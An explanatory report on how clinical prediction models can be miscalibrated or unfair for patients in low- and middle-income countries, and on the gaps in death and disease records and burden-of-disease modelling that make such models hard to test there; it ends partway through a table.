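# Fairness of clinical prediction models when training data underrepresent low- and middle-income countries

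## What makes a clinical prediction model fair or unfair across countries?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that a disease is present or that an outcome such as death will occur. Doctors use these probabilities to decide who should get a drug, a scan or a bed in intensive care. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and say that very few reach routine practice.

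Few of the patients whose data are used to build clinical prediction models live in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), a World Bank grouping that includes most of the world's population. A model can be accurate for the patients who supplied its data but badly wrong for patients in another country, and the error may go unnoticed where death records are incomplete. Researchers who study fairness examine whether a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others. They have mostly compared groups within rich countries, usually by race or sex, but the same methods apply when the groups are countries.

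### From patient records to a risk estimate

A hypothetical score for adults who arrive at hospital with pneumonia gives one point each for being 65 or older, having low blood pressure and being confused. These three items are the score's predictors. To build the score, the developers calculate the share of earlier patients who died at each score and use it as the predicted risk of death: 2% for no points, 8% for one, 20% for two and 40% for three. A confused 70-year-old with normal blood pressure has two points, so the predicted risk is 20%.

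Real models work on the same principle, but they usually give their predictors unequal weights, and machine-learning models may combine hundreds of predictors. Training, which statisticians also call development, fits the formula to data from patients whose outcomes the developers already know.

Discrimination and calibration describe how good the predictions are. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, which, when the outcome is death, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 20 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should die. The simplest summary of calibration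 is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of outcomes divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average. Even when the ratio is exactly 1, overestimates for some patients may cancel underestimates for others, so Collins and colleagues recommend plotting observed against predicted risk over the whole range.

A prediction model usually looks more accurate on the patients used to build it than on other patients. Collins and colleagues measured this effect with data from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten noise variables, then tested each model on the same patients used to build it. With small samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data.

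External validation, which tests the finished model on patients from a place or period that did not supply its training data, guards against this kind of overly favorable result, among other problems. One such test is not conclusive. Collins and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" at all, because performance varies with the population, period and place. They want a separate test for each population in which the model will be used.

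Two of their examples show how much test results can differ. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, left out one region of the UK at a time, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the omitted region. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is reassuring about regions of one country with one national health system, but it is little evidence about performance elsewhere. Collins and Altman found that the Framingham risk score for heart disease, an American model that British guidance once recommended, overestimated risk in British men of every age. Its calibration did not carry over to Britain, even though both countries are rich.

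### One score in two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals adopt the pneumonia score. Each has 1,000 patients with the same mix of points, so the score predicts 100 deaths at each. Hospital A has 100 deaths and Hospital B has 200, perhaps because Hospital B's patients arrive later in their illness or its oxygen runs short. None of the three predictors captures this difference.

| Points | Patients at each hospital | Predicted risk | Predicted deaths | Deaths at Hospital A | Deaths at Hospital B |
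|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The O/E is 1.0 at Hospital A and 2.0 at Hospital B, but the score ranks patients slightly better at B, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.81 at A. Anyone who compared the hospitals on AUC alone would conclude that the score suits Hospital B very well, even though it predicts only half the actual risk for every patient there.

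Inaccurate predictions cause harm when hospitals use them to make decisions. Suppose both hospitals give intensive monitoring to patients with a predicted risk of 15% or more. In each, the 250 patients with two or three points get it. At Hospital A, this is the right group. At Hospital B, the 250 patients with one point have a real risk of 16%, so they should be monitored too under the hospital's rule, but the score puts their risk at 8% and they go to an ordinary ward. Forty of them die, though monitoring would not have saved them all.

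Overestimating risk also does harm. A hospital using a model with an O/E of 0.5 would fill scarce beds with patients whose real risk was below the hospital's threshold.

### Two definitions of fairness, and why they conflict

The most direct definition of fairness is calibration within each group. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome in every group. The pneumonia score is unfair by this definition because it is miscalibrated at Hospital B.

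Equalized odds, another widely used definition of fairness, requires every group to have the same true-positive rate (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, also called sensitivity) and the same false-positive rate (the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags). *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) describes a stricter version that must hold at every possible threshold, which requires the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate to be identical across groups.

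The uncorrected score does fairly well on equalized odds. It flags 70 of the 100 patients who die at Hospital A and 140 of the 200 who die at Hospital B, a true-positive rate of 70% at both. The false-positive rates are 20% at A and 14% at B. If Hospital B corrects the calibration by doubling every predicted risk, patients with one point move to 16% and cross the threshold. The true-positive rate at B then rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 40%. Every predicted risk is now correct at both hospitals and the 250 patients get monitoring, but the gap in error rates is much wider than before.

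This is no accident of the numbers chosen. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged patients who have it. Out of all patients, the share whom the model flags correctly is sensitivity × *p*. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the share of patients without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

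FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

A model could have a PPV of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8 for the same disease in two countries with different prevalence. Where prevalence is 10%, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 80 of them and 80 of the 900 healthy patients, a false-positive rate of about 9%. Where prevalence is 30%, it flags 240 of the 300 patients with the disease and 240 of the 700 without it, a false-positive rate of about 34%. Flagged patients are equally likely to have the disease in both countries, and the model catches the same share of the sick, but a healthy person in the second country is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm.

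Fairness could instead require equal error rates, such as 80% sensitivity and a 9% false positive rate in every country. A flagged patient would then have a 50% chance of disease in the low-prevalence country and a 79% chance in the high-prevalence country, so no single predicted risk could be right for both. This conflict disappears only if prevalence is equal or the model makes no mistakes. Pfohl and colleagues make a similar, more general point that a model usually cannot satisfy conflicting fairness criteria at the same time.

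Training a model to make similar predictions across groups can also worsen its performance. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and patient attribute, with varying penalties for differences in the distribution of predictions between groups. The penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups in almost every case.

For a model that guides treatment at a fixed risk threshold, calibration within groups is the more important of the two definitions, because a miscalibrated model puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold, as at Hospital B. But a model that gave every patient at Hospital A a risk of 10% and every patient at Hospital B a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated in both and useless for choosing whom to monitor. Error rates therefore still matter, particularly where a false alarm means a long journey or a bill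 the family cannot pay. Both definitions also treat the recorded outcome as correct, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that they mislead when the record is a biased proxy for what happened. For example, if Hospital B had registered only half its deaths, its O/E would have been 1.0 and the model would have appeared well calibrated there.

### Which groups to compare

Mathematical definitions of fairness treat a group as a label on each patient, so the label can be a country or a hospital as well as a personal trait. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023), in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, trace the popular fairness criteria to American anti-discrimination law, which helps explain the usual focus on race and gender. They propose colonial history, national income and country of origin as attributes that set African countries apart from Western ones.

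Country is the easiest of these to use. A validation study can compute an O/E for each country, and the results will probably differ because countries differ in disease, in treatment and in who reaches a hospital at all. Hospitals within a country can differ for some of the same reasons. Scanners vary in quality, and some hospitals have laboratories while others send patients elsewhere for tests. Colonial history is harder to use as a label. According to the paper, it applies to every African country except Ethiopia and Liberia, so it hardly separates one African patient from another. It is more useful for explaining who chose the research question and who holds the data.

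Groups within a country matter because an accurate national average can hide prediction errors for them. Suppose 300 of the patients at Hospital A, where the O/E is 1.0, come from villages and 700 come from the city, and the score predicts 30 deaths among the villagers and 70 among the city patients. If 51 villagers and 49 city patients die, the total is still 100, but the O/E is 1.7 for the villagers and 0.7 for the city patients.

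Comparing the groups most familiar from American studies may not reveal such a gap. Asiedu and colleagues note that about 80% of Africans are black by the usual racial definition, that most identify by nationality and ethnicity instead, and that health questionnaires there do not typically include race. An audit by race at a hospital in Lagos would put nearly all its patients in one group. Comparing ethnic groups may reveal more, since Africa has over 3,000 of them and access to care can follow ethnic lines. Asiedu and colleagues also list language, religion, literacy, disability and rural residence. For India, they cite Bhatt and colleagues, who name region and caste in their work on language software.

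Some of the relevant groups are defined by a medical condition, such as HIV. HIV can change how the cervix looks in a photograph, so a model that screens such images for cancer may perform differently in women who have the virus. The pneumonia score does not include HIV status, so it will underestimate the risk for infected patients if they die more often than others with the same number of points. This error would matter far more where a fifth of patients have HIV than where almost none do.

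Researchers can check whether a model is fair to a group only if the records identify that group. *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, a later and fuller study by Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, sorts attributes by whether they have customarily been collected. Age, gender, rural or urban location and education usually have been. Ethnicity, religion and skin tone can be collected but usually have not been. Several attributes are also sensitive, and recording them can expose people to harm. According to the same study, 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality, which makes sexual orientation dangerous to record in a hospital file.

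The evidence for these lists is mostly literature review and opinion. The study surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa and interviewed experts on health, policy and machine learning. Participants singled out colonial history, country of origin and national income as likely sources of bias, though most of the public saw no direct link between AI and colonialism. These answers show what people expect to go wrong but don't measure the error in any model. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the same size in the same five countries, which ran online in English and required respondents to have a secondary education and some familiarity with AI. The survey therefore left out people who speak only a local language or cannot read, even though they are among the groups listed as at risk.

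*Nteasee* reports that 33% of respondents would use a tool that was less accurate for some group, 31% would not, and 35% said it would depend. Clinicians in the expert group considered a foreign diagnostic model with three known faults, and nine of them were most troubled that it did worse for African Americans, whom they thought similar to their own patients. Their worry is reasonable, but a model's performance for African Americans, whether good or bad, is an unreliable guide to how it would perform for those patients. Asiedu and colleagues caution in a 2023 paper that good results across racial groups in the United States may not carry over to other countries, because the causes of the disparities may be different.

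### What "LMIC" covers

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, in US dollars at exchange rates averaged over three years. The thresholds from July 2026 to June 2027, as given in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), are these:

| Income group | National income per person, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 |
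| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | More than $14,375 |

"LMIC" here means every group in the table except the high-income one. Some papers use the same letters for the lower-middle group alone, which can mislead readers comparing studies. The income ceiling of the upper-middle group is twelve times that of the low-income group. The World Bank list for the year to June 2026 put 129 economies in the three groups together, including China, Brazil, India, Malawi and Somalia. A model trained in Shanghai therefore counts as an LMIC model, but that gives a doctor in Malawi very little reason to trust it.

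Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* traces the lowest income threshold to the Bank's rules for cheap loans in the 1980s, and points out that incomes show no natural break at any of the thresholds. The income figures also don't account for differences in local prices. A country can also change group because its statistics were revised, without any change in its patients. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that moved up in July 2026. Jordan moved up mainly because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought. For Togo, the deciding factor was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%.

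Averages also hide differences within a country. In *Reclaiming the new era in global health*, Yerramilli and Chopra (2026) cite India, whose lower-middle-income label covers both states in extreme poverty and states with substantial capacity. They also argue that global health should stop organising itself around income groups, since hookworm in rural Alabama and tuberculosis in London have much the same underlying causes as they do elsewhere. This argument is only partly persuasive for prediction models. Income groups are useful for counting whose data researchers have used, because every country has a public label. But they are a poor guide to whether a model will work in a particular hospital, and a result from one LMIC should not replace a test in another.

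## How many deaths and diseases in low- and middle-income countries are recorded?

Testing a prediction model in a new country requires a record of what happened to patients there. For deaths, the best source is civil registration and vital statistics (CRVS), the official records of births, deaths and causes of death and the statistics that governments compile from them. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects cause-of-death data from its 194 member states. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), about 61 million people died in 2023, but WHO received a detailed and meaningful cause for only about 12 million of these deaths.

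| Deaths in 2023 | Millions | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 61 | 100% |
| Reported to WHO with a cause | 21 | 34% |
| Reported with a detailed code | 15 | 25% |
| Reported with a detailed and meaningful code | 12 | 20% |

Most of the missing data never reached WHO. For 40 million deaths, nobody registered the death, nobody recorded a cause, or the country sent WHO no recent data. The 21 million figure is partly a projection, because WHO used only countries with data from 2019 or later and extended their figures to 2023 using the trend from 2000 to 2019. An earlier edition, WHO's *World Health Statistics 2017*, gave a higher figure of 27 million out of 56 million deaths in 2015. The two editions may have used different rules for including countries, so the drop is weak evidence that recording has got worse.

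A hospital can test some models without national records by using deaths on its own wards, but it usually does not know which patients died after going home. If a model correctly predicts 100 deaths within 30 days of admission and 40 of them happen at home, counting only the ward deaths gives an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 0.6 instead of 1.0.

### From a household to a statistic

When someone dies at home in a village, the death enters the official statistics only if someone, usually a relative, reports it to a registrar, and many families have little reason to do so. According to WHO's *SCORE Global report on health data systems and capacity, 2020*, which assessed 133 countries, families in some parts of Bangladesh need no permission to bury a body, and Brazil, Ghana and Liberia have unregulated cemeteries that require no documents. A death certificate helps a widow claim a pension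 or an inheritance, but the poorest families have little to inherit. Some discover only years later, when land changes hands, that they need the certificate, and then face a penalty for registering late.

When someone dies in hospital, a doctor can fill in the international medical certificate, which records the underlying cause of death, meaning the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to it. When someone dies at home, there may be no doctor to do this. Get in the Picture's *Registering all deaths and causes of deaths* (2025), part of a United Nations review of Asia and the Pacific, found that deaths outside health facilities or without a medical practitioner made up between 6% and 83% of recorded deaths across countries. Only 30% of the countries and territories in the review used verbal autopsy, an interview with the dead person's family or carers, to assign causes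 to such deaths.

WHO's SCORE assessment found that high-income countries recorded a cause for 95% of the deaths they registered, compared with 26% in lower-middle-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. The low-income figure comes from only four countries, because the others had no registration data to analyse.

A coder then gives the certificate a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), so that a heart attack has the same code in Peru and Nepal. Some countries report only a condensed list of broad causes, which explains the fall from 21 million deaths to 15 million in the table above.

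Another 3 million deaths drop out because their codes are too vague or implausible to serve as an underlying cause. Researchers call these garbage codes, and WHO's list of them includes sepsis, heart failure, kidney failure and cancer at an unspecified site. If a doctor wrote only "heart failure" on the woman's certificate, a researcher could not tell whether it followed a heart attack, long-standing high blood pressure or a damaged valve.

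In 2023, garbage codes were assigned to about 15% of deaths in high-income countries, 20% in upper-middle-income countries and 30% in lower-middle-income countries, though the last figure rests on data from only 18 countries. The share in high-income countries has stayed at about 15% since 2000, which WHO attributes mainly to the difficulty of choosing a single underlying cause for old patients with several illnesses. Circulatory diseases account for a third of all garbage codes. Deaths from heart disease, which many models predict, are therefore among those that researchers are most likely to miscount.

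Digitisation can fail at any of these steps. A paper certificate in a district office is not counted in the national figures until someone sends it on or types it into a computer. The SCORE assessment had details of registration systems in 75 countries. The law met the recommended standard in 85% of them, but only 39% had adequate electronic exchange of data between local, regional and central offices.

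Finally, the country must send its data to WHO. By the end of 2025, 18% of member states had reported their 2024 deaths. Another 34% were between one and five years behind, and 16% were more than five years behind, so their latest data predate the covid-19 pandemic. The remaining 32% had never reported causes of death. Between 2019 and 2023, 91% of high-income countries sent WHO some cause-of-death data, compared with 63% of upper-middle-income, 30% of lower-middle-income and 8% of low-income countries.

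Even when a country reports deaths to WHO, the data may cover only part of the country. WHO labels such data in its mortality database, for example as "Brazil (North and North-east)". A researcher who missed the label could mistake the death rates of two regions for those of the whole country.

### Where the gaps are largest

WHO has compared its six regions in two ways. For the SCORE assessment, it calculated completeness, the share of all deaths that a country registers. In the 2026 report, it graded each country's cause-of-death data on how long the country had reported, how detailed its codes were and what share of all deaths were recorded with a meaningful cause.

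| WHO region | Deaths registered (data from 2013–2018) | Countries with high-quality cause data (2013–2023) | Countries with very-low-quality or no cause data (2013–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10% | 1 of 47 | 43 of 47 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 55% | 2 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| South-East Asia | 61% | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Western Pacific | 82% | 7 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Americas | 91% | 19 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
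| Europe | 98% | 35 of 53 | 2 of 53 |

The registration percentages in WHO's SCORE report, published in February 2021, are based on data from 2013 to 2018. WHO's 2024 fact sheet, *Civil registration and vital statistics*, repeats the regional percentages without giving those years, so they look much more recent than they are. The European figure covers countries with only 2.6 million deaths a year, so large parts of the region are missing from it. The African figure covers more deaths, 9.3 million a year, of which governments registered about 921,000. Africa's registration rate may have risen above 10% since then, but the more recent grades for cause-of-death data give little sign that the region has caught up.

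The completeness of death registration is hardest to measure where it is low. It is calculated by dividing the number of registered deaths by an estimate of total deaths, often from a demographic model, so an error in the estimate makes the completeness figure wrong too.

Published figures differ on the share of countries that register at least 90% of their deaths. The SCORE assessment found 40%, while the UN Statistics Division's *Birth and Death Registration Completeness* gives 68%. The UN figure also includes territories, which may explain part of the difference. Doris Ma Fat, a data expert at WHO, gave a number closer to the SCORE result in an interview for EMJ's medical news report *79th World Health Assembly* (2026). She said that only 73 of the 194 member states (38%) could regularly produce death counts.

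A country can register most deaths and still have poor data on their causes. If it registers 95% of deaths but gives 30% of those a garbage code, only about 67% of all deaths have a meaningful cause recorded. WHO calls this share usability. Among countries that report detailed codes, 57% had a usability of at least 80%, while 15% fell below 60%. Countries that report no detailed codes are excluded, so these figures overstate the quality of cause-of-death data worldwide.

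During the covid-19 pandemic, figures for deaths from all causes were at least half complete in more than 90% of high-income countries, fewer than half of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income countries. WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died worldwide between 2020 and 2023 than expected, about three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries attributed to covid-19. For the poorest countries, that estimate relies on statistical models rather than death counts.

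Income does not fully determine how well a country records deaths. In the SCORE assessment, several lower-middle-income countries registered more than 90% of deaths, while some upper-middle-income countries registered less than 75%.

### Countries that have improved

Bangladesh and Indonesia each registered fewer than 10% of deaths in 2015. *Get in the Picture* reports that by 2024, Bangladesh registered 43% and Indonesia 57%. Across Asia and the Pacific, about 6.9 million deaths a year, or 21% of the total, go unregistered.

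Iran improved its data on causes of death even more. WHO reported in 2017 that Iran recorded detailed causes for 90% of deaths, up from 5% in 1999. Thailand and the Philippines cut their share of garbage codes between 1998 and 2019, after training doctors to certify deaths and improving how coders chose the underlying cause. Only just over half of the countries and territories covered by the Asia-Pacific review regularly taught certification and coding.

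Very small countries may have too few deaths to keep a skilled coder in practice. Since 2024, Fiji, Tonga and Tuvalu have shared the work by sending death records, with names removed, to a regional team of coders through a secure digital workspace. Bhutan, which has nearly 5,000 deaths a year, has built the newest version of the ICD into its electronic patient system and trained more than 1,300 health workers to use it.

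Morocco previously collected causes of death through a central system that covered about 30% of the population. Local offices now enter the data on a web platform, where software assigns the codes and automatic checks flag errors. WHO reports that coverage has risen substantially and that the share of ill-defined causes has fallen, but does not give the new figures.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with more than 100 million people, began a pilot in 2021 to code the causes of hospital deaths. WHO advises caution with the results because most deaths in the country occur outside health facilities. People who die in hospital probably live closer to a hospital, or can better afford care, than people who die at home. The pilot has shown that staff can do the coding, but its results are a poor guide to the causes of death across the country.

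### Records of illness

The law usually requires someone to report a death, but not most illnesses. A case of illness is recorded only if the patient reaches a clinic, the clinic makes the diagnosis and someone writes it down.

Disease registries are meant to list every diagnosed case of a disease in a defined population. Countries also collect reports from health facilities. In the SCORE assessment, 98% of countries had national figures on the success of tuberculosis treatment, compared with about two-thirds for new cancer diagnoses by type, about 60% for hospital deaths by diagnosis and 48% for severe mental disorders. WHO credits many years of donor support for the good coverage of tuberculosis, HIV and immunisation. These percentages include countries whose national figures may have missed cases, and fewer than one country in five had comprehensive, documented quality checks on data from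 its hospitals or primary care clinics.

Researchers can't use national totals to train a prediction model or test its individual predictions. If a district reports 400 cases of pneumonia and 30 deaths, nobody can tell from those numbers whether the patients who died were the ones with low blood pressure. Researchers need each patient's predictors and outcome in the same record.

Where hospitals keep paper records, someone has to find each file and copy it into a database before researchers can use it. Lost pages and illegible entries leave gaps, and the files of patients who died may be harder to trace than those of patients who return for check-ups. Electronic records don't need to be copied by hand, but they still lack laboratory results for patients who were never tested. Hospitals with electronic records are also likely to be larger and better funded, so a model trained on their data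 may work best for their patients. The SCORE assessment found that 62% of countries had a national digital health strategy, but only 21% had one that met at least 85% of the recommended standards.

Household surveys can reach people who never visit a clinic. They can measure how common a condition is in the whole population and how this varies between rich and poor or between city and village. A survey that collects data from each person only once can help test a model that detects an existing disease, such as HIV, but it cannot show who will have a stroke in the next ten years. Surveys are also not designed to capture all causes of death.

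Many of the countries with the weakest registration depend on these surveys, and foreign donors pay for most of them. Between 2013 and 2018, low-income countries averaged 0.9 national surveys a year, compared with 0.7 in upper-middle-income countries. Governments in low-income and lower-middle-income countries fully funded only 6% of their surveys.

### The 2025 aid cuts

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) have covered more than 90 lower- and middle-income countries, each roughly every five years. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes them as a way to check official records and to replace missing ones. The surveys focus on the health and survival of mothers and children, and in recent years have also collected data on HIV and malaria. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided most of the money, and the American company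 ICF ran the programme with national agencies.

USAID's support for the Demographic and Health Surveys ended in February 2025. According to the Devex news report *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, the US government cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run from 2024 to 2029, and more than two dozen active surveys stopped. The losses went beyond household interviews on general health, because the programme also included malaria surveys and assessments of health facilities (*When Health Data Go Dark*, a 2025 article on the closure).

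Access to older data was also at risk. The *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025), from the American population research organisation PRB, puts the programme's core work at about 20% of its USAID funding. This work included the free datasets, reports and tools that researchers use worldwide. Without it, a country could finish its fieldwork and still have no established way to share the results.

The programme has since restarted with less funding. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation gave ICF a three-year emergency grant, which the DHS Program says is mainly to keep its website and data available, add new datasets and help complete some surveys. Other donors and host countries are paying to finish selected surveys. In January 2026, the DHS Program announced in *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* that new surveys were under way and that the programme still included data from more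 than 470 surveys.

The effect on other data systems is harder to establish. WHO estimates that international aid for health was 30% to 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023, and its director-general warns that data and surveillance systems are eroding. Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation, funds some work on death registration. It supported Morocco's new platform and is funding the expansion of shared coding in the Pacific. These projects may be less exposed to the loss of American government money, but they still depend on outside donors.

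Jerving (2026) concludes in the Devex report that the DHS programme needs a leaner structure and a smaller annual budget to last. Specialists were still discussing gaps in its funding at a May 2026 meeting described in PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*. The Gates grant should end around July 2028. Most countries had a survey only about every five years, so the grant is too short to cover a full cycle.

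## How do global burden-of-disease studies estimate what was never recorded?

Where nobody recorded a death or its cause, researchers often use an estimate from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington runs the study with money from the Gates Foundation. The latest round, GBD 2023, estimates deaths from 292 causes in 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023, by age and sex. The results have no gaps, so they include an estimate of stroke deaths even for countries that reported no causes of death.

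A burden-of-disease estimate can set the average risk in a prediction model for a country without its own data. It can also be used to check whether the model's predictions there are too high or too low. For both uses, it matters how much of the estimate came from the country's own records rather than from other places.

### Cleaning the records

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) bases its GBD 2023 estimates on 55,761 sources, 11,474 of them new since the previous round, GBD 2021. Death registration supplies data on all 292 causes. The other sources include verbal autopsies, surveys, censuses, cancer registries, police records and small tissue samples from dead bodies.

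The number of sources is a poor guide to coverage, because some countries supply data year after year and others supply almost none. The study had registration data on causes of death from 83 countries for 2020, 67 for 2021 and 38 for 2022, so its estimates for the latest years depend more on modelling.

The raw records are not comparable between countries, so the researchers adjust them in several steps. Where a record lacks the person's age or sex, they estimate it from the pattern in more detailed data. They then reassign deaths with garbage codes to specific diseases and injuries.

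A hypothetical country registers 6,000 deaths in a year. Doctors code 1,000 of them as stroke, 4,000 as other specific causes and 1,000 with garbage codes. If researchers reassign 200 of the garbage-coded deaths to stroke, the stroke total rises to 1,200, or 20% of registered deaths. If they reassign 400, the share is 23%, and if they reassign none, it is 17%. The certificates are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the reassignment rule. Errors in that rule distort estimates most where garbage codes are common, as in many lower-middle-income countries.

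Naghavi and colleagues exclude records that are too poor to adjust. They drop a source for a given place and year if more than 50% of its deaths have major garbage codes or if it captures less than 50% of deaths. These rules removed 283 country-years of data (a country-year is one year of data from one country). The hypothetical country's records pass both tests, since they are 60% complete and only 17% of registered deaths have garbage codes.

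The pandemic years needed another correction because doctors had recorded some covid-19 deaths under other causes. The researchers used a machine-learning algorithm to find causes of death that rose suddenly above their earlier trend. Where this excess rose and fell with the covid-19 death rate, they reassigned a corresponding part of it to covid-19.

### From registered deaths to all deaths

The records that remain still miss some deaths, so the researchers estimate the total for each cause by multiplying its share of recorded deaths by an estimate of all deaths in the country.

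Suppose the hypothetical country has an estimated 10,000 deaths a year. It registers 6,000, and 20% of those are from stroke after deaths with garbage codes are reassigned to specific causes. Applying that share to all 10,000 deaths gives an estimate of 2,000 stroke deaths. This is right only if stroke is equally common among the 4,000 unregistered deaths. If it causes only 10% of those, perhaps because more villagers die of infections, the true number is 1,200 + 400 = 1,600, and the estimate is 25% too high.

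The size of the error depends on two quantities. Let *c* be completeness, and let *r* be the share of strokes among unregistered deaths divided by their share among registered deaths. Then:

Scaled figure ÷ true number = 1 / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*]

In the example, *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, which gives 1/0.8 = 1.25. The table shows the same ratio for other values.

| Completeness | Strokes half as common among unregistered deaths | Equally common | Twice as common |
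|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A twofold difference between registered and unregistered deaths hardly matters when registration is 95% complete, but at 50%, the lowest level the study accepts, it makes the figure a third too high or too low.

GBD does the scaling separately for each age group and sex. This removes the error that would arise if, for example, most unregistered deaths were of infants, but not the error from differences between people of the same age, such as a 60-year-old who dies in a city hospital and one who dies in a village.

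The estimate of total deaths also affects whether the study uses a country's records. If that estimate were 12,500, the 6,000 registered deaths would be only 48% of the total, and the study would exclude them. It roughly doubles the deaths from a source just above the cut-off but uses none from a source just below it. The researchers need some cut-off, but a biased record of 48% of a country's deaths is not obviously a worse guide than patterns from its neighbours.

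### Countries with no usable records

The total number of deaths comes from a separate analysis, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), which found that governments registered 59.8% of the world's deaths between 2015 and 2019. The share was 99.6% in the study's high-income region but 6.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. If some African countries register more than half of their deaths, others must register almost none.

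Where registration is this weak, the demographers rely on household surveys and censuses. Some surveys ask women about every child they have borne and whether each is still alive, which gives childhood death rates. They also ask about siblings, which gives adult death rates. The American aid cuts of 2025 stopped many of these surveys, and so threaten the modelled estimates as well as the original data. The demographers also used data from 38 sites, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where field teams follow everyone in a small area and record deaths as they happen.

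A statistical model called OneMod then combines this information. It uses covariates, which are facts about a place that help to predict its death rate:

- the Socio-demographic Index, a score that combines income per person, years of schooling and births to women under 25;
- the death rate from HIV;
- the death rate from covid-19;
- whether the place is an island;
- the estimated share of deaths due to known risk factors, such as high blood pressure and smoking.

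The model begins with the worldwide relationship between these covariates and death rates at each age. It then adds trends for each of seven large regions and an adjustment for each country. Finally, it smooths the remaining unexplained variation across neighbouring ages and years. Good records can move an estimate well away from the worldwide pattern, but without them it stays close to the value predicted from the country's covariates and region.

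For individual causes of death, Naghavi and colleagues mostly use a different tool, the Cause of Death Ensemble model (CODEm), which covers 214 causes. CODEm fits many statistical models with different combinations of covariates, tests how well each predicts data it was not fitted to, and combines the results. The researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which formula best predicts deaths from, for example, stroke. They use other methods for causes with very little data or unusual patterns.

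As a simplified example, suppose the covariates predict 80 stroke deaths per 100,000 people in a country with no records. Neighbouring countries with records have rates 25% higher than the covariates predict for them. The country's estimate is then 80 × 1.25, or 100 per 100,000. If its hospitals are much worse than its neighbours' at treating high blood pressure and the true rate is 130, nothing in the data will correct the estimate.

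CODEm can test its models only against recorded deaths, so the tests show how well the models predict for places that have data. That accuracy may not carry over to countries where recording is weakest, because the conditions that prevent registration, such as poverty or war, also change what people die of. Clinical prediction models have the same problem when developers test them only in the kinds of hospitals that supplied the training data.

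To help users judge the evidence, the study publishes ratings of registration and verbal autopsy data by country and year. The ratings range from one to five stars, depending on how complete the data are and how many deaths have garbage codes. They measure the quality of the records, not the accuracy of the final estimates. A country with poor records could still have a good estimate if its neighbours really are similar, but users cannot confirm this without better records.

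Estimates of illness also depend on modelling. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) draws on more than 120,000 sources for diseases and injuries and 59,000 for risk factors. The researchers have begun to replace their main tool for estimating prevalence with one that follows each generation as it ages. This should improve estimates for diabetes, for example, if people now aged 40 have more of it than their parents did at that age. An error in estimated prevalence matters for a model that detects disease, because prevalence affects what share of the patients it flags are really ill.

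### How far the estimates move

Each round of GBD replaces all earlier estimates, including those for years long past, so comparing rounds shows how much the figures depend on data and methods. The largest changes in the 2023 round were in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Group in sub-Saharan Africa | Change in estimated death rate, GBD 2021 to GBD 2023 |
|---|---|
| Both sexes, aged 5–14 | 87.3% higher |
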